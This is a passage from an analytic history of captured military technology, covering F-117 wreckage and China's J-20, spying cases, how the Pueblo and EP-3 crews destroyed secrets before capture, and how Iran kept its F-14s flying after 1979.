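The evidence about China is weaker. A senior Serbian military official told the Associated Press that some pieces reached foreign military attachés, but the article does not give their nationalities. On 7 May, 41 days after the shootdown, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Washington called the strike a mistake. The Diplomat's *25 Years Later* (2024) reports that Western security experts said the embassy's military attaché had been gathering F-117 parts there to send to China. The South China Morning Post's *How the 1999 Belgrade embassy bombing by US was a ‘wake-up’ call* treats the story as rumour.

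China probably obtained some wreckage. Pieces lay in open fields for days, farmers had no reason to refuse a buyer, and Yugoslavia was on good terms with Beijing. But these accounts don't name anyone who sold, carried or received a piece, or identify which pieces China got.

### What a fragment shows

An aircraft is hard to detect on radar if little of the radar's energy returns to the receiver. Because of the fourth-root rule, designers must cut the echo to one ten-thousandth to reduce the detection range to a tenth, and they need several methods to do it.

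The most important is shape. A flat metal plate acts like a mirror, and seen face-on it returns an enormous echo:

radar cross-section = 4π × area² ÷ wavelength²

An object's radar cross-section measures how large it appears to a radar. A flat plate of one square metre has a calculated cross-section of about 14,000 square metres when it directly faces a radar with a wavelength of 3 cm. Tilting the plate by a few degrees sends nearly all of the echo in another direction. The F-117's designers therefore built its body from flat panels, angled so that they seldom faced a radar directly.

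Once the panels point away from the radar, much of the remaining echo comes from their edges, which scatter radar waves in many directions. In 1962, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a book in Moscow on how to calculate this scattering. The US Air Force's Foreign Technology Division, which also reported on the borrowed MiGs, had the book translated in 1971. Denys Overholser, an engineer at Lockheed, used Ufimtsev's theory in a computer program that could predict the echo of a shape made of flat panels. The computers of the 1970s could not handle the calculations for curved surfaces, which is why the F-117 has so many flat ones.

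The Americans got a key part of their stealth technology from a Soviet publication, without capturing anything. Chinese engineers could read the same work. A published theory can also be more useful than a wreck, because an engineer can apply it to a completely different aircraft.

Coatings absorb some of the radar energy that reaches the aircraft and turn it into heat. The front and rear edges of the F-117's wings had a non-metallic honeycomb structure that did not reflect radar. Joints between panels must fit precisely, because a gap, a step or a raised screw can scatter waves back to the radar. The spinning blades at the front of an engine reflect radar strongly, so the F-117 had grids over its air intakes, with openings too small for most radar waves to pass through.

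A captor with only fragments would learn much more about some of these features than others:

| Feature | What a fragment can show | What the captor must still work out |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Little that photographs had not already shown | The right shape for a different aircraft |
| Coating and wing edges | Ingredients, layers, thickness, and how much radar energy a sample absorbs | How to make the materials consistently, apply them evenly and repair them |
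| Joints | How closely panels fit, if a joint survives undamaged | How to keep that precision across a whole aircraft |
| Hidden engine faces | The spacing and material of the grid, if it survives | How to hide the engine without starving it of air |

The coating was probably the most valuable part of the wreck. A laboratory needs only a small piece to analyse it, and photographs reveal almost nothing about it. But fire, impact and weeks in a field can change a coating, and one sample does not show which of its properties come from the design and which from damage.

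Engineers can also test captured fragments to find the radar frequencies that the coating absorbs less well. The F-117 was in any case easier to detect with some radars than with others. British operators said in 1991 that they could detect it with an older long-wave radar. Shaping works less well against long waves because they are closer in size to parts of the aircraft and no longer reflect as if from a mirror.

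### The claim about the J-20

The J-20 first flew on 11 January 2011, while the American defence secretary, Robert Gates, was visiting China. Later that month the Associated Press published the claim that the F-117 had contributed to the aircraft.

The article's main source was Admiral Davor Domazet-Lošo, Croatia's military chief of staff during the Kosovo war. He said that Croatian intelligence had reported Chinese agents crossing the crash region and buying parts from farmers. He added that "we believe" China used the parts to learn about stealth and reverse-engineer it. The article does not quote any of the intelligence reports, and the claim about how China used the parts is his own inference. Croatia had fought Serb forces earlier in the 1990s, so it had good reasons to watch Serbia closely, but its officials were not neutral.

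Other experts found the idea plausible. Zoran Kusovac, a military consultant in Rome, said that the Yugoslav leader Slobodan Milošević routinely shared captured Western equipment with China and Russia, and that both wanted the F-117 most. Alexander Neill, of the Royal United Services Institute in London, thought it very likely that the Serbs had shared what they recovered. Alexander Huang, a specialist on China's air force at Tamkang University in Taiwan, called Domazet-Lošo's claim "a logical assessment" and said there was no stronger candidate for the source of the J-20's stealth.

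Huang's argument holds only if China needed a foreign source and had no better one. None of the three men claimed to have seen the wreckage in a Chinese laboratory or traced a part of the J-20 to it.

China denied the claim on 25 January. The newspaper Global Times quoted an unnamed defence ministry official who dismissed it, and China maintained that the aircraft was entirely its own design (Associated Press, 2011). The official said it was "meaningless to respond to such speculations" (Kompas, 2011). The denial isn't strong evidence, because any government would say the same and the quoted remarks don't address whether China had obtained pieces of the wreckage.

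There are better reasons to doubt that China benefited from the wreck. An opinion column in Asia Times recalls that when people first linked the embassy bombing to the wreck, an American officer reportedly answered that China lacked the industrial capability to benefit from the design. That was reasonable in 1999, because Chinese industry had struggled badly with the Spey engine. It became less convincing as Chinese factories improved, but by then the F-117 was even further out of date.

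The F-117 is also a slow bomber made of flat panels, while the J-20 is a supersonic fighter with smoothly curved surfaces like the American F-22's. Designing an aircraft of that shape requires calculations that the F-117's designers could not do, and a piece of an F-117 wing would not have shown Chinese engineers how to do them.

Russia had been publicly promised wreckage and had much more experience than China in designing fighters. Its stealth fighter, the T-50, first flew in January 2010, a year before China's J-20, but did not enter regular service until the end of 2020. The J-20 entered service in 2017, slightly earlier than the date of around 2018 that US intelligence had forecast (Erickson 2011). Money and engines may explain Russia's delay, so the comparison cannot prove that the wreck was useless. But if the wreck had been decisive, we would expect Russia to have done better.

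### An engineer who travelled to China

On 24 January 2011, the day before the Chinese denial, a judge in Hawaii sentenced Noshir Gowadia to 32 years in prison. Gowadia worked for the aircraft maker Northrop from about 1968 to 1986 and helped design the propulsion system of the B-2 stealth bomber. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Hawaii Man Sentenced to 32 Years in Prison for Providing Defense Information*, trial evidence showed that he made six trips to China between July 2003 and June 2005 and received at least $110,000.

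Gowadia designed an exhaust nozzle that would make a Chinese cruise missile harder for heat-seeking missiles to detect. He also helped with tests, analysed the results and predicted how well an American air-to-air missile could lock on to the improved version. His Chinese clients could ask him the reasons for a design, whereas engineers studying a captured fragment have to guess them. He could also apply tacit knowledge, which a wreck doesn't contain, directly to their missile.

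The case is much better documented than any transfer of wreckage. After 41 days of trial, a jury convicted the former B-2 engineer on 14 counts and acquitted him on three, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order Denying Motion to Vacate, Set Aside, or Correct a Sentence* (2015). The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Former B-2 engineer gets 32 years for selling secrets to China* (2011) reports that his lawyers had argued he gave China only unclassified information. The jury rejected that argument for two of the transfers, a presentation and a computer file, and an appeals court upheld the convictions in 2014.

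But the China counts concerned the heat of a cruise missile's exhaust, not radar coatings or a fighter, so people who cite Gowadia as a source of the J-20's stealth claim more than the verdict established.

### Files chosen from a list

Su Bin, a Chinese citizen living in Canada, ran a small company that dealt in aviation equipment. He admitted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement for Defendant Su Bin* to conspiring with two people in China to steal military data from American companies between October 2008 and May 2014. One of the two broke into a company's computers and e-mailed Su lists of the files he found. Su marked the useful ones, the hacker stole them, and Su translated some into Chinese.

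Most of the known files concerned the C-17, a Boeing transport aircraft without stealth features. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016), Su went through one list of 1,467 pages and highlighted 146 files and folders. The hacker claimed to have taken 85,000 C-17 files, while the Air Force Office of Special Investigations' *Cyber espionage for the Chinese government* gives more than 630,000. Whatever the number, using stolen files also required absorptive capacity, in this case someone like Su who could tell which ones mattered.

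Stolen design files can be far more useful than a fragment of wreckage. The Council on Foreign Relations lists detailed drawings, measurements of wings and fuselage, wiring layouts and flight test data among the stolen material. The C-17 thieves could download drawings instead of having to make their own, like the Soviet engineers who copied the B-29. A drawing can also give the allowed variation in a part's size, which nobody can determine from a single specimen.

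Su's group also obtained documents on two American stealth fighters. One was a training presentation about the launcher that ejects missiles from inside the F-22, where they are carried so that they don't reflect radar. The other was a flight test plan for the F-35 that took Lockheed employees nearly 60,000 hours, or about 30 years of work for one person. In an e-mail quoted in Defense News' *Chinese Businessman Pleads Guilty of Spying on F-35 and F-22* (2016), Su wrote that such material would let China "stand easily on the giant's shoulders".

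Su was trying to sell the data, so he had a reason to exaggerate. The dates also limit what these two documents could have contributed to the J-20. The hacker photographed the F-22 presentation in April 2010, nine months before the J-20's first flight. By then, its designers must already have settled its shape. Su edited the F-35 test plan in March 2012, more than a year after that flight. The plan might have helped the Chinese organize later tests, but it couldn't have shaped the prototype.

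The plea agreement describes Su's partners only as Chinese citizens in China. Prosecutors identified them as military officers, and the Justice Department repeated this when a judge sentenced Su to 46 months in prison. Su admitted the thefts, but it remains an inference that the stolen files contributed to any particular Chinese aircraft.

### How much the wreck contributed

The Diplomat notes that China was already developing a stealth fighter in 1999. Chengdu, the company that built the J-20, had flown another modern fighter, the J-10, a year before the shootdown. Its engineers could draw on published scattering theory, photographs of every American stealth aircraft, and computers far better than those Lockheed had used in the 1970s. They also had more than a decade after the shootdown to build and test their own designs. This domestic work probably explains most of the J-20, though it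 is the hardest part to document because China keeps its records secret.

The wreck may have saved Chinese and Russian chemists some time on coatings and wing structures by showing them materials that worked on a real aircraft. The CIA estimated that Western technology saved Soviet weapons projects at most two to five years, and the wreck probably saved less, since that estimate covered far more than pieces of a single crash. Even two to five years would have brought the J-20 forward only if coatings were delaying it, and nobody outside China has shown that they were.

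## Destroying secrets before capture: the USS Pueblo and the EP-3 at Hainan

The US Air Force could have bombed the F-117 wreckage, but civilians reached it first. A military has a better chance of protecting its secrets if a crew is still aboard to destroy the equipment before the captor arrives. American crews tried this on the spy ship USS Pueblo in 1968 and on an EP-3 spy plane in 2001. Each crew had roughly half an hour and left behind a great deal for the captor to study. In both cases, though, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes American codes and breaks foreign ones, concluded that losing the cipher machines did little harm by itself.

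### The capture of the Pueblo

The Pueblo was a US Navy ship that listened to radio signals off North Korea. A similar ship, the Banner, had sailed the same route about a year earlier and had only been harassed. According to NSA's *The TRS Program Part II*, the agency warned tentatively, over the holidays, that the Pueblo's voyage was probably unwise, and the warning had little influence.

On 23 January 1968 a North Korean submarine chaser approached the USS Pueblo in international waters, 15.8 miles from the nearest land. Three torpedo boats and two MiG fighters followed half an hour later, according to the U.S. Naval Cryptologic Veterans Association's *USS PUEBLO Assault*. North Korean fire killed one crewman and wounded several others before soldiers boarded the ship. North Korea held the crew for 11 months and still displays the ship at a war museum in Pyongyang.

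NSA's *Cryptographic Damage Assessment* (1969), based on interviews with the released crew, lists ten cipher machines of four types aboard the Pueblo. One KL-47 encrypted messages before transmission, two KW-7s encrypted teletype traffic as it went out, and three KWR-37s and four KG-14s handled the Navy's broadcasts to its ships. The ship also carried spare parts, seven maintenance manuals and the secret settings for January to March.

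Some of this should not have been aboard. The crew could not use the KG-14s because they had no settings for them. They also still had settings from November and December 1967, although Navy rules required the ship to destroy each month's material by the 15th of the next month. The Navy had mailed the ship a list of what to destroy, but the Post Office had returned it as undeliverable. Under the rules, the sailor in charge should have destroyed the material without the list, but he had not.

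The Pueblo carried 539 classified documents and pieces of equipment, according to Station HYPO's *The Cost of Capture* (2025). The crew had 30 to 45 minutes to destroy the machines. One person destroying all 539 items in that time would have had to finish one every three to five seconds.

### Hammers and waste cans

The sailors opened the cipher machines, pulled out the circuit boards and knocked the components off with hammers. The room was too crowded for anyone to swing a sledgehammer or fire axe properly. They spent 15 to 20 minutes smashing the KL-47 and its rotors, the wired wheels that scrambled the letters. By the time they reached the second KW-7, the North Koreans were aboard. The sailors couldn't find a heavy tool, so they threw most of the machine's boards against a wall.

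The Pueblo's crew did not try to destroy the spare parts kits for three of the four types of cipher machine. Two of the kits were under the desk where an operator was in radio contact with a Navy station in Japan.

The crew also failed to destroy many of the papers. They tried to burn documents indoors in waste cans, but the smoke forced the men onto the open deck, where North Korean fire wounded several of them. The burning then practically stopped, about half an hour before the boarding. The crew left two bags of documents on the deck that had been packed to be thrown overboard. They also tore up about half of the maintenance manuals and left the pieces on the floor.

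The NSA could confirm the destruction of only three documents, all codes for January, which someone had tied to a tool box and thrown into the sea. Throwing material overboard was quick and it worked, but the crew did this with none of the cipher machines and only a few circuit boards.

The NSA thought the North Koreans could very probably assemble at least one working KW-7, one KWR-37 and one KG-14 from the surviving boards and spares. Station HYPO reports that the crew destroyed only about 5 percent of the electronic equipment and that up to 80 percent of the classified items may have been compromised.

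The North Koreans also captured the technicians who maintained the machines. One of them drew simplified diagrams of the KW-7 that contained errors. An electronics expert later pointed out the errors, and when the technician claimed a poor memory, the expert produced the diagrams from the captured manual and told him to explain them. The North Koreans could eventually have worked out the same things from the hardware and manuals, but the NSA estimated that these interrogations saved them three to six months.

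### A machine and its keys

A cipher machine scrambles a message according to a secret setting, called a key. Suppose a simple machine moves each letter forward in the alphabet by the number of places given by the key. With the key 3, 11, 7, 20, the word SHIP becomes VSPJ. Someone who captures the machine learns that it shifts letters, but not by how much. The key 2, 18, 2, 25 would turn TANK into VSPJ as well, so the captor can't tell which word the sender meant.

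Real machines produce a very long series of such numbers from a short key, and their designers try to leave no faster way to find the key than trying every possibility. The EP-3's cipher devices used keys of 128 binary digits, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys. A computer testing a trillion keys a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all.

The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy gets the equipment. The NSA designed its machines on this principle. Its director, General Marshall Carter, told Congress that the agency assumed enemies would sometimes capture its equipment and made users change keys at least every 24 hours. According to the NSA's *Post Incident Reviews and Damage Assessment*, the agency therefore saw no need for an emergency change of machines after the Pueblo's capture.

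Keys are also much easier to replace than machines. The day after the capture, the Navy told everyone who shared the Pueblo's main keys to stop using them, and by 1 March it had replaced the remaining codes.

The keys from November and December were a bigger problem. Replacing a key protects future messages, but someone who recorded old messages can still decrypt them with the old key. The NSA doubted that North Korea had recorded enough American traffic to do this, but thought the Soviet Union might have. The NSA could not work out the damage. It had assumed in January 1968 that the ship no longer had the old keys, and by the time the crew came home and corrected this, much of the broadcast traffic analysts needed to review no longer existed.

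Two official judgements of the capture sound contradictory, but both can be right because they concern different losses. The NSA called the threat to American communications minimal, while another official evaluation, quoted in DVIDS's *USS Pueblo Captured (23 JAN 1968)*, called the loss of the machines' logic "a major intelligence coup without parallel in modern history". A rival that understands good American machines can build better ones of its own, making its messages harder for the Americans to read. North Korea also learned from the captured documents which of its signals the Americans were intercepting, and it changed its communications security afterwards.

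### John Walker's keys

The NSA's reassurance depended on the keys staying secret, but by January 1968 they were no longer secret. John Walker, a US Navy radio specialist, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in October 1967 and offered to sell secrets. According to Station HYPO, he left a package of KW-7 keys for the Soviets in the Virginia countryside in early January 1968, a few weeks before North Korea captured the Pueblo. He later recruited his son, his brother and a friend, and the spying continued until his arrest in 1985.

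NSA's *Report on the Assessment of Cryptographic Damage* (1969) had described almost exactly this danger. Louis Tordella, the agency's deputy director, wrote that detailed knowledge of American cipher practice would "greatly facilitate" the use of keys obtained by spying. The enemy would still need to know which circuit a key belonged to and have accurately timed recordings of the messages. Tordella did not know that a spy had been supplying such keys for well over a year.

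*John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System*, by the security writer Schneier, quotes a 2001 thesis in which Major Laura Heath asks why one of the Navy's systems was "so completely defenseless against one rogue sailor". Part of the reason is surely that every ship receiving a broadcast needed the same key, so one person with access could betray the messages sent to all of them.

Walker sold keys, and North Korea captured machines that could use them. Rijmenants (2014), who writes about the history of cipher machines, says the Soviets decrypted high-level US Navy messages for years. USNI News' *John Walker Spy Ring* (2014) reports that Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary when Walker was caught, concluded that the Soviet Union had made significant gains in naval warfare because of Walker.

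The Soviets probably examined the Pueblo's machines. Carter thought it reasonable to assume that North Korea had passed some of the captured material on to them, and Unredacted's *The USS Pueblo* (2013) reports that a later NSA history also considered this likely.

It is much less clear how much the captured machines added to what Walker sold. He also supplied complete technical drawings and repair manuals, so Soviet engineers might have built their own equivalents without the Pueblo. When the NSA modified the KW-7, he sold the Soviets the new manuals too. A real machine must have helped engineers check the drawings, but Walker's material was probably more useful in the long run, since a captured machine does not show later changes.

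Some people believe that Moscow had North Korea seize the ship to get KW-7. Christensen's *Review of Act of War* traces this claim to a 1999 television documentary that relied on an interview with Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB officer. The timing fits the claim, but one interview is weak evidence. The Soviet Union also had a reason to leave American spy ships alone, because it operated its own off the American coast and the two countries had an informal understanding not to attack each other's. Rijmenants (2011) treats the question as open.

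### Half an hour over the South China Sea

On 1 April 2001 a US Navy EP-3E with 24 people aboard was listening to Chinese military signals about 70 nautical miles from the island of Hainan. A Chinese fighter flew up beside it three times, and on the third it hit the EP-3's left outer propeller and broke in half. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died. The EP-3 rolled almost upside down and lost some 14,000 feet before its pilot, Lieutenant Shane Osborn, regained full control and headed for the nearest airfield, a Chinese base on Hainan.

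The Navy and the NSA finished a joint investigation that July. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked their report, and The Intercept published most of it as *10th Anniversary Edition EP-3 Damage Assessment* (2017). According to the report, the aircraft landed 29 minutes after the collision, and the crew stayed inside for about 26 minutes more. The Intercept's accompanying news article, *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017), puts the landing about 40 minutes after the collision.

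The crew spent the first minutes preparing to jump. Osborn then ordered them to get ready to land in the sea and begin destroying secret material. When he decided to try to land on Hainan instead, most of them did not know, because the damaged aircraft was too noisy and they had disconnected from the intercom. Some realized only when they saw land or heard the landing gear come down.

This mistake mattered because, under squadron rules, a crew ditching in water more than 6,000 feet deep should let secret material sink with the aircraft. The officer responsible for intercepted communications expected to ditch and chose not to throw anything out. Operators packed documents into satchels, put them in a cabinet, and stowed an undamaged laptop full of analysis software in the galley.

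Other crew members smashed equipment. They had no shredder, and their only axe was a dull hatchet about 16 inches long. They hit the exposed screens and controls but did not reach the tuners and signal processors, which mattered more. Someone used a metal box of cipher keys as a club until it burst open and scattered the keys around the cabin. One officer threw laptops and papers out of a hatch while three people held on to him. In the confusion, the crew also destroyed the pilots' emergency checklists.

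They did much better with the cipher equipment. They threw out an estimated 95 percent of the keys and codebooks and zeroized (erased the keys or data in) all 16 cipher devices left aboard. The devices overwrote their memory several times, which the investigators considered completely effective.

The crew tore up the remaining paper keys by hand, but American experts had shown that they could reassemble key tape torn in the same way, and the Chinese kept some of the pieces. The NSA replaced all but one of the exposed keys within 15 hours. Replacing the last, which authenticated satellite navigation signals for 250,000 users around the world, took 11 days. Even in a well-designed system, a secret takes longer to replace when many users share it.

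### What China could examine

China released the crew after 11 days but would not let the aircraft fly out. Technicians from its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, removed the engines, wings and tail, and the pieces went to Georgia by cargo plane. The technicians removed the engines on 23 June, 83 days after the landing, so China had the EP-3 for longer than Japan had Belenko's MiG-25.

The most sensitive material was software for interpreting other countries' signals. One portable computer could process 40 kinds of data signals linking radars, weapons and command posts, and the laptop in the galley held analysis programs and their source code. The NSA could not make this software useless by changing a key. The investigators noted that the codemakers had planned for capture, while the builders of the listening equipment had assumed that crews would always protect or destroy it.

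Chinese engineers also examined a device for querying other aircraft's identification equipment. They could learn from the documents which Chinese signals the Americans wanted and that American listeners could locate and identify Chinese submarines. The crew had trapped a tape in its recorder by cutting the power, and the recorder came back without it. The tape held 45 minutes of Chinese naval communications, some of them unencrypted.

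The investigators rated the damage to American codes as low, meaning the United States could recover with normal effort. They also rated the overall damage to American signals intelligence against China as low, but the damage to collection by aircraft and other mobile units as medium. In making these ratings, they assumed that China would make full use of everything it found. By July 2001 the NSA had seen no resulting change in Chinese communications, though three months was too short to rule one out.

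In 2010 the journalist Seymour Hersh reported that the losses had been worse. He wrote that in late 2008 the NSA picked up Chinese transmissions containing details of American naval movements, apparently from American messages that China had decrypted. But he did not explain how this was linked to the EP-3, and the link is doubtful because the crew had erased the machines' keys and the NSA soon replaced the rest.

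The investigators praised Osborn for saving the crew. They concluded that the crew had enough time to throw out everything sensitive, and they blamed the failure to do so mostly on poor preparation. Only one of the 24 people aboard had ever taken part in an in-flight destruction drill. Fifteen had heard about the procedures without practising them, and eight had received no training at all. By contrast, the crew had often practised preparing to bail out, and they did it well under the same conditions after the collision.

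The crew also carried more than the flight required, including notes on Russia, India and the Persian Gulf and nearly a month's worth of keys for after the flight. The list they left at their base was incomplete, and investigators discovered some of the secret material only when the aircraft came back. The squadron owned electronic key loaders that can hold many keys and erase them quickly, but the crew brought paper keys instead.

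| | USS Pueblo, 1968 | EP-3, 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | 30–45 minutes for the machines, 10–15 useful minutes for documents | 29 minutes before landing, about 26 more on the ground |
| Secret material aboard | 539 documents and pieces of equipment, including 10 cipher machines | Six portable computers, at least 16 cipher devices, and an unknown number of documents |
| Method | Hammers, axes, tearing, burning in waste cans | Zeroizing, throwing things out of a hatch, a dull hatchet, tearing |
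| Main losses | Cipher machine parts and manuals, old keys, intelligence documents | Analysis software, documents on Chinese signals, a few keys |
| Changes afterwards | New keys, and a review to limit what ships and aircraft carried | New keys, better protection of data, more crew training |

The NSA had ordered its review in 1969 so that crews would carry only the material their missions required. When the EP-3 landed at Hainan in 2001, surplus material was again a large part of the problem.

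### Erasing without a crew

The crews of the Pueblo and the EP-3 could see capture coming. A drone has no crew, and its operator may have lost contact long before it comes down, so it has to erase its own secrets by a rule its designers chose in advance. Not every owner tries this, and investigators in Ukraine have found unencrypted computing modules in drone wrecks.

Automatic erasure has to be fast, because a crash can cut the power in a fraction of a second. A drone that stores 16 gigabytes and can overwrite 400 megabytes per second would need 40 seconds to erase everything. If the owner has encrypted the data, the drone only has to erase the key, which takes far less than a second. The EP-3 investigators recommended encryption for laptops for a similar reason. An owner can also encrypt a model's weights, although this has limits.

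Deciding when to erase is harder. If a drone waits too long, the captor may reach it first or the battery may fail. If it erases too early, the owner loses a working drone, perhaps mid-mission.

Both American crews still needed some of the equipment they were supposed to destroy. The Pueblo's operator kept the radio link open, and the spare parts under his desk survived. The EP-3's crew began destroying their secure radios while they still needed them and lost contact until after the landing. Cutting the power to one radio had erased its stored frequencies. The crew regained contact only because an officer remembered the right frequency and they had not yet zeroized that radio's cipher device. The investigators recommended that future procedures list the equipment a crew should leave intact until they no longer need it.

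A designer can compare the two possible mistakes. Erasing makes sense when the chance that the enemy will get the drone is higher than

cost of a mistaken erasure ÷ (cost of a mistaken erasure + cost of losing the secrets)

If a mistaken erasure wastes a $2,000 drone and losing its secrets would cost the owner $100,000, the drone should erase them once the chance of capture passes about 2 percent. If losing them would cost only $500, it should wait until the chance reaches 80 percent. Nobody can estimate these numbers precisely, but the example shows why a cheap attack drone and a secret reconnaissance aircraft need different rules.

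The drone also has to estimate the chance of capture from a few sensors. Losing the radio link is a poor sign, because jamming is common where armies use these drones. If a lost link triggered erasure, an enemy who worked this out could use a jammer to make the drones erase themselves. A hard impact is better evidence, but it may destroy the erasing circuit, and a drone that lands softly in a field might not detect one. A switch that detects someone opening the case reacts even later and needs power.

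A drone could avoid the power problem by keeping the key in memory that goes blank when the electricity fails. It would then lose the key even if the battery died or the erasing circuit broke. But a loose connector in flight would have the same effect, much as cutting the power did to the EP-3's radio. This matters less on the ground, where the crew can load the key again. In the air, the drone needs a backup battery to keep the key through a short interruption, and after a crash that battery could preserve the key for the captor.

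## Weapons left with others: Iran after 1979 and the Stinger buyback

The United States could replace the cryptographic keys it lost with the Pueblo and the EP-3, but it had no similar remedy for the weapons it had sold to Iran, an ally until the 1979 revolution, or the Stinger anti-aircraft missiles it gave Afghan fighters from 1986. It had supplied these weapons in working order, with training, so their holders could use them immediately. But the weapons depended on parts that wore out or expired.

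### What Iran held in 1979

In the early 1970s Soviet MiG-25s were flying into Iranian airspace, and the Shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, wanted a fighter that could stop them. He chose the F-14 Tomcat, a two-seat US Navy jet with swing wings and a radar that could follow 24 targets at once. Its main weapon was the Phoenix, a missile weighing almost 1,000 pounds and designed to hit bombers at long range.

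Iran ordered 80 F-14s and received 79. The Space Review's *The last days of the Persian Cats* gives the final order for Phoenix missiles as 714, while Smithsonian magazine's *Persian Cats* gives 633. Only 284 of the missiles had arrived by late 1978, including ten for training. The number of F-5s, a small and fairly simple American fighter, is less certain. The CIA's *Iran's Air Force* (1984) counts 175 in September 1980, but *IRAN*, another CIA report on the air force's decline, gives 135. Iran also had American F-4 fighters, Hawk anti-aircraft missiles and TOW anti-tank missiles.

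Iran had bought all this American equipment legally, but after the revolution it no longer had American help, which put it in much the same position as a captor. It was still far better off than most captors. The F-14 sale had included ten years' worth of spare parts, and 120 pilots and radar officers had completed their training by 1979. American manufacturers had also taught Iranian technicians to maintain the engines, electronics and weapons.

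Much of this know-how left the country. According to Smithsonian magazine, 27 F-14 pilots left Iran in 1979, and many technicians went with the departing Americans. An Iranian officer, Captain Rassi, recalled that technicians from Hughes, which made the Phoenix missile, sabotaged 16 of the missiles before they left. News reports implied that they had ruined all of Iran's Phoenixes, but the rest were safe in sealed cases in underground bunkers. The Iranians later repaired the 16 with parts stolen from the US Navy.

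The new government at first saw little use for the F-14s and discussed selling them back, according to Michigan Public's *Airstrikes may have destroyed Iran's last F-14s, ending a long, strange saga* (2026). It changed its mind when Iraq invaded in September 1980.

### Keeping the F-14s flying

The CIA estimated that Iran had 76 F-14s when the war began, about 30 of them operational. By July 1984 Iran had lost six, and only 10 to 15 of the remaining 70 were operational. Most of the decline in operational aircraft therefore came from F-14s that Iran still had but could not fly.

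Mechanics kept some F-14s flying with parts taken from grounded ones. Suppose each F-14 has one radar part that lasts 300 flying hours, so 70 aircraft hold 21,000 hours' worth. Twenty aircraft flying 200 hours a year each would use up that supply in just over five years. At 50 hours a year each, it would last 21 years. Real parts fail at different rates, and the first essential part to run out grounds the aircraft. Iran flew its F-14s hard during the war, on patrols of four to six hours with two or three refuellings in the air. By 1984 it had used nearly all the parts from its stripped aircraft.

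New parts were hard to buy because only the United States and Iran flew the F-14. In 1981 an Iranian agent asked the London office of Grumman, the aircraft's maker, for parts, but Washington blocked the sale, according to The National Interest's *The F-14 Tomcat is the Backbone of the Iranian Air Force*. Iranian buyers could get tyres and seats from arms dealers, and sometimes electronics at inflated prices. The CIA reported that the buyers found many suppliers by contacting companies listed in a Swiss defence publication, but that F-14 parts were almost impossible to obtain. Parts for the F-5 were easier to get, probably because many other countries flew it.

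Iran therefore relied on smugglers too. In 1985 American authorities arrested eight people in an investigation into F-14 parts allegedly stolen from the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. In 1998 an Iranian-born American pleaded guilty to trying to smuggle F-14 parts and received five years in prison.

In 1985 and 1986 officials in the Reagan administration also secretly sold Iran about 2,000 TOW missiles and some Hawk missiles and parts, first through Israel and then directly. They hoped to free American hostages in Lebanon, and some of them sent part of the profits to rebels in Nicaragua. The shipments helped Iran's ground forces and air defences much more than its F-14s.

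By 1984 Iran had been trying without much success to make its own engine parts for the older F-4, with help from Swiss and Filipino technicians. In late 1986 American intelligence agencies and Grumman engineers examined 132 F-14 parts and nine cases of Iranian F-14 parts to judge whether Iran could make its own, according to The Boresight's *Russian Tactical Adaption* (2015). StrategyPage's *Iranian F-14s Fly Again* (2008) reports that Iran made some F-14 parts and that Russia made others to order.

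Smithsonian magazine argues that Iran had to ground F-14s because it lacked qualified mechanics, and that people wrongly blame a lack of parts. The CIA's report supports both explanations. It describes severe shortages of parts, aircraft grounded by improper maintenance, and some 120 foreign technicians who did or supervised difficult repairs. The two problems probably made each other worse, because an inexperienced mechanic is more likely to throw away a part that still works.

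Estimates of how many F-14s Iran could use vary widely, partly because they count different things. The Aviationist's *Israeli Air Force Strikes Iranian F-14 Tomcat Fleet at Isfahan Air Base* (2026) distinguishes F-14s with fully working radar and weapons from those suitable mainly for training. Some counts also depend on what observers can see from above. The CIA's *OPERATIONAL STATUS OF IRANIAN AIRCRAFT* found 14 to 20 F-14s that appeared operational at the end of 1983.

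| Date | F-14s in working order | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 1980 | about 30 | CIA |
| End of 1983 | 14–20 | CIA |
| 1984 | 10–15 | CIA |
| 1984 | 40 | Smithsonian magazine |
| 1986 | 25 | Smithsonian magazine |
| January 2008 | 3 | StrategyPage |
| 2019 | 24 | The Aviationist |
| Early 2026 | about 10 | Michigan Public |

The CIA's figure for 1984 may be too low, because 25 F-14s flew over Tehran during a celebration in 1985, though an aircraft can take part in a flypast without a working radar. Iraqi pilots underestimated the fleet too. In February 1986, one who had just been shot down by F-14s told his Iranian interrogator that Iran had no operational F-14s left.

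### The shredder and the air strikes

When the US Navy retired its last F-14s in 2006, the Pentagon would normally have stored them in the Arizona desert for possible reuse, but they contained parts that Iran could hardly get anywhere else. In January 2007 the Pentagon suspended sales of spare F-14 parts, and that year workers began tearing the aircraft apart with a shearing machine. By August 2009 only 11 were left in the desert.

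The United States lost little by this, since the Navy already had newer fighters. But the measure came only after Iran had been smuggling parts for more than 20 years, and Iran kept some F-14s flying for most of the next 20.

Air strikes probably ended the fleet before the shortage of parts did. *Iranian F-14 ‘Persian Tomcats’ Obliterated In Israeli Airstrike* (Rogoway, 2025) reported that Israel destroyed two F-14s at Mehrabad airport in Tehran in June 2025. Israel released footage of strikes on three more the same month. On 7 March 2026 it attacked the main F-14 base, at Isfahan. Satellite images taken two days later show two destroyed F-14s and probably a third, according to The War Zone's *Iranian F-14 Tomcats Meet Their Doom In Israeli Airstrikes* (2026). The Space Review counts at least eight. Tom Cooper, an aviation historian who has written several books on Iran's F-14s, says some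 of the targets were wooden decoys, which may explain the difference.

The Space Review concludes that the last of Iran's F-14s are gone. In *US 'Maverick Act' hints at final destruction of Iran's Tomcat fleet*, Jennings (2026) sees a hint of this in an April 2026 US bill that would allow one retired F-14 to be restored to flying condition. This inference is reasonable, because Congress would have less reason to worry about parts reaching Iran if Iran had no F-14s to put them in. The Monexus (2026) reports that a video of an Iranian F-14 landing appeared online in June 2026, but it may have been filmed earlier. Iran may have a few left, though probably too few to matter in a war.

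### What Iran copied

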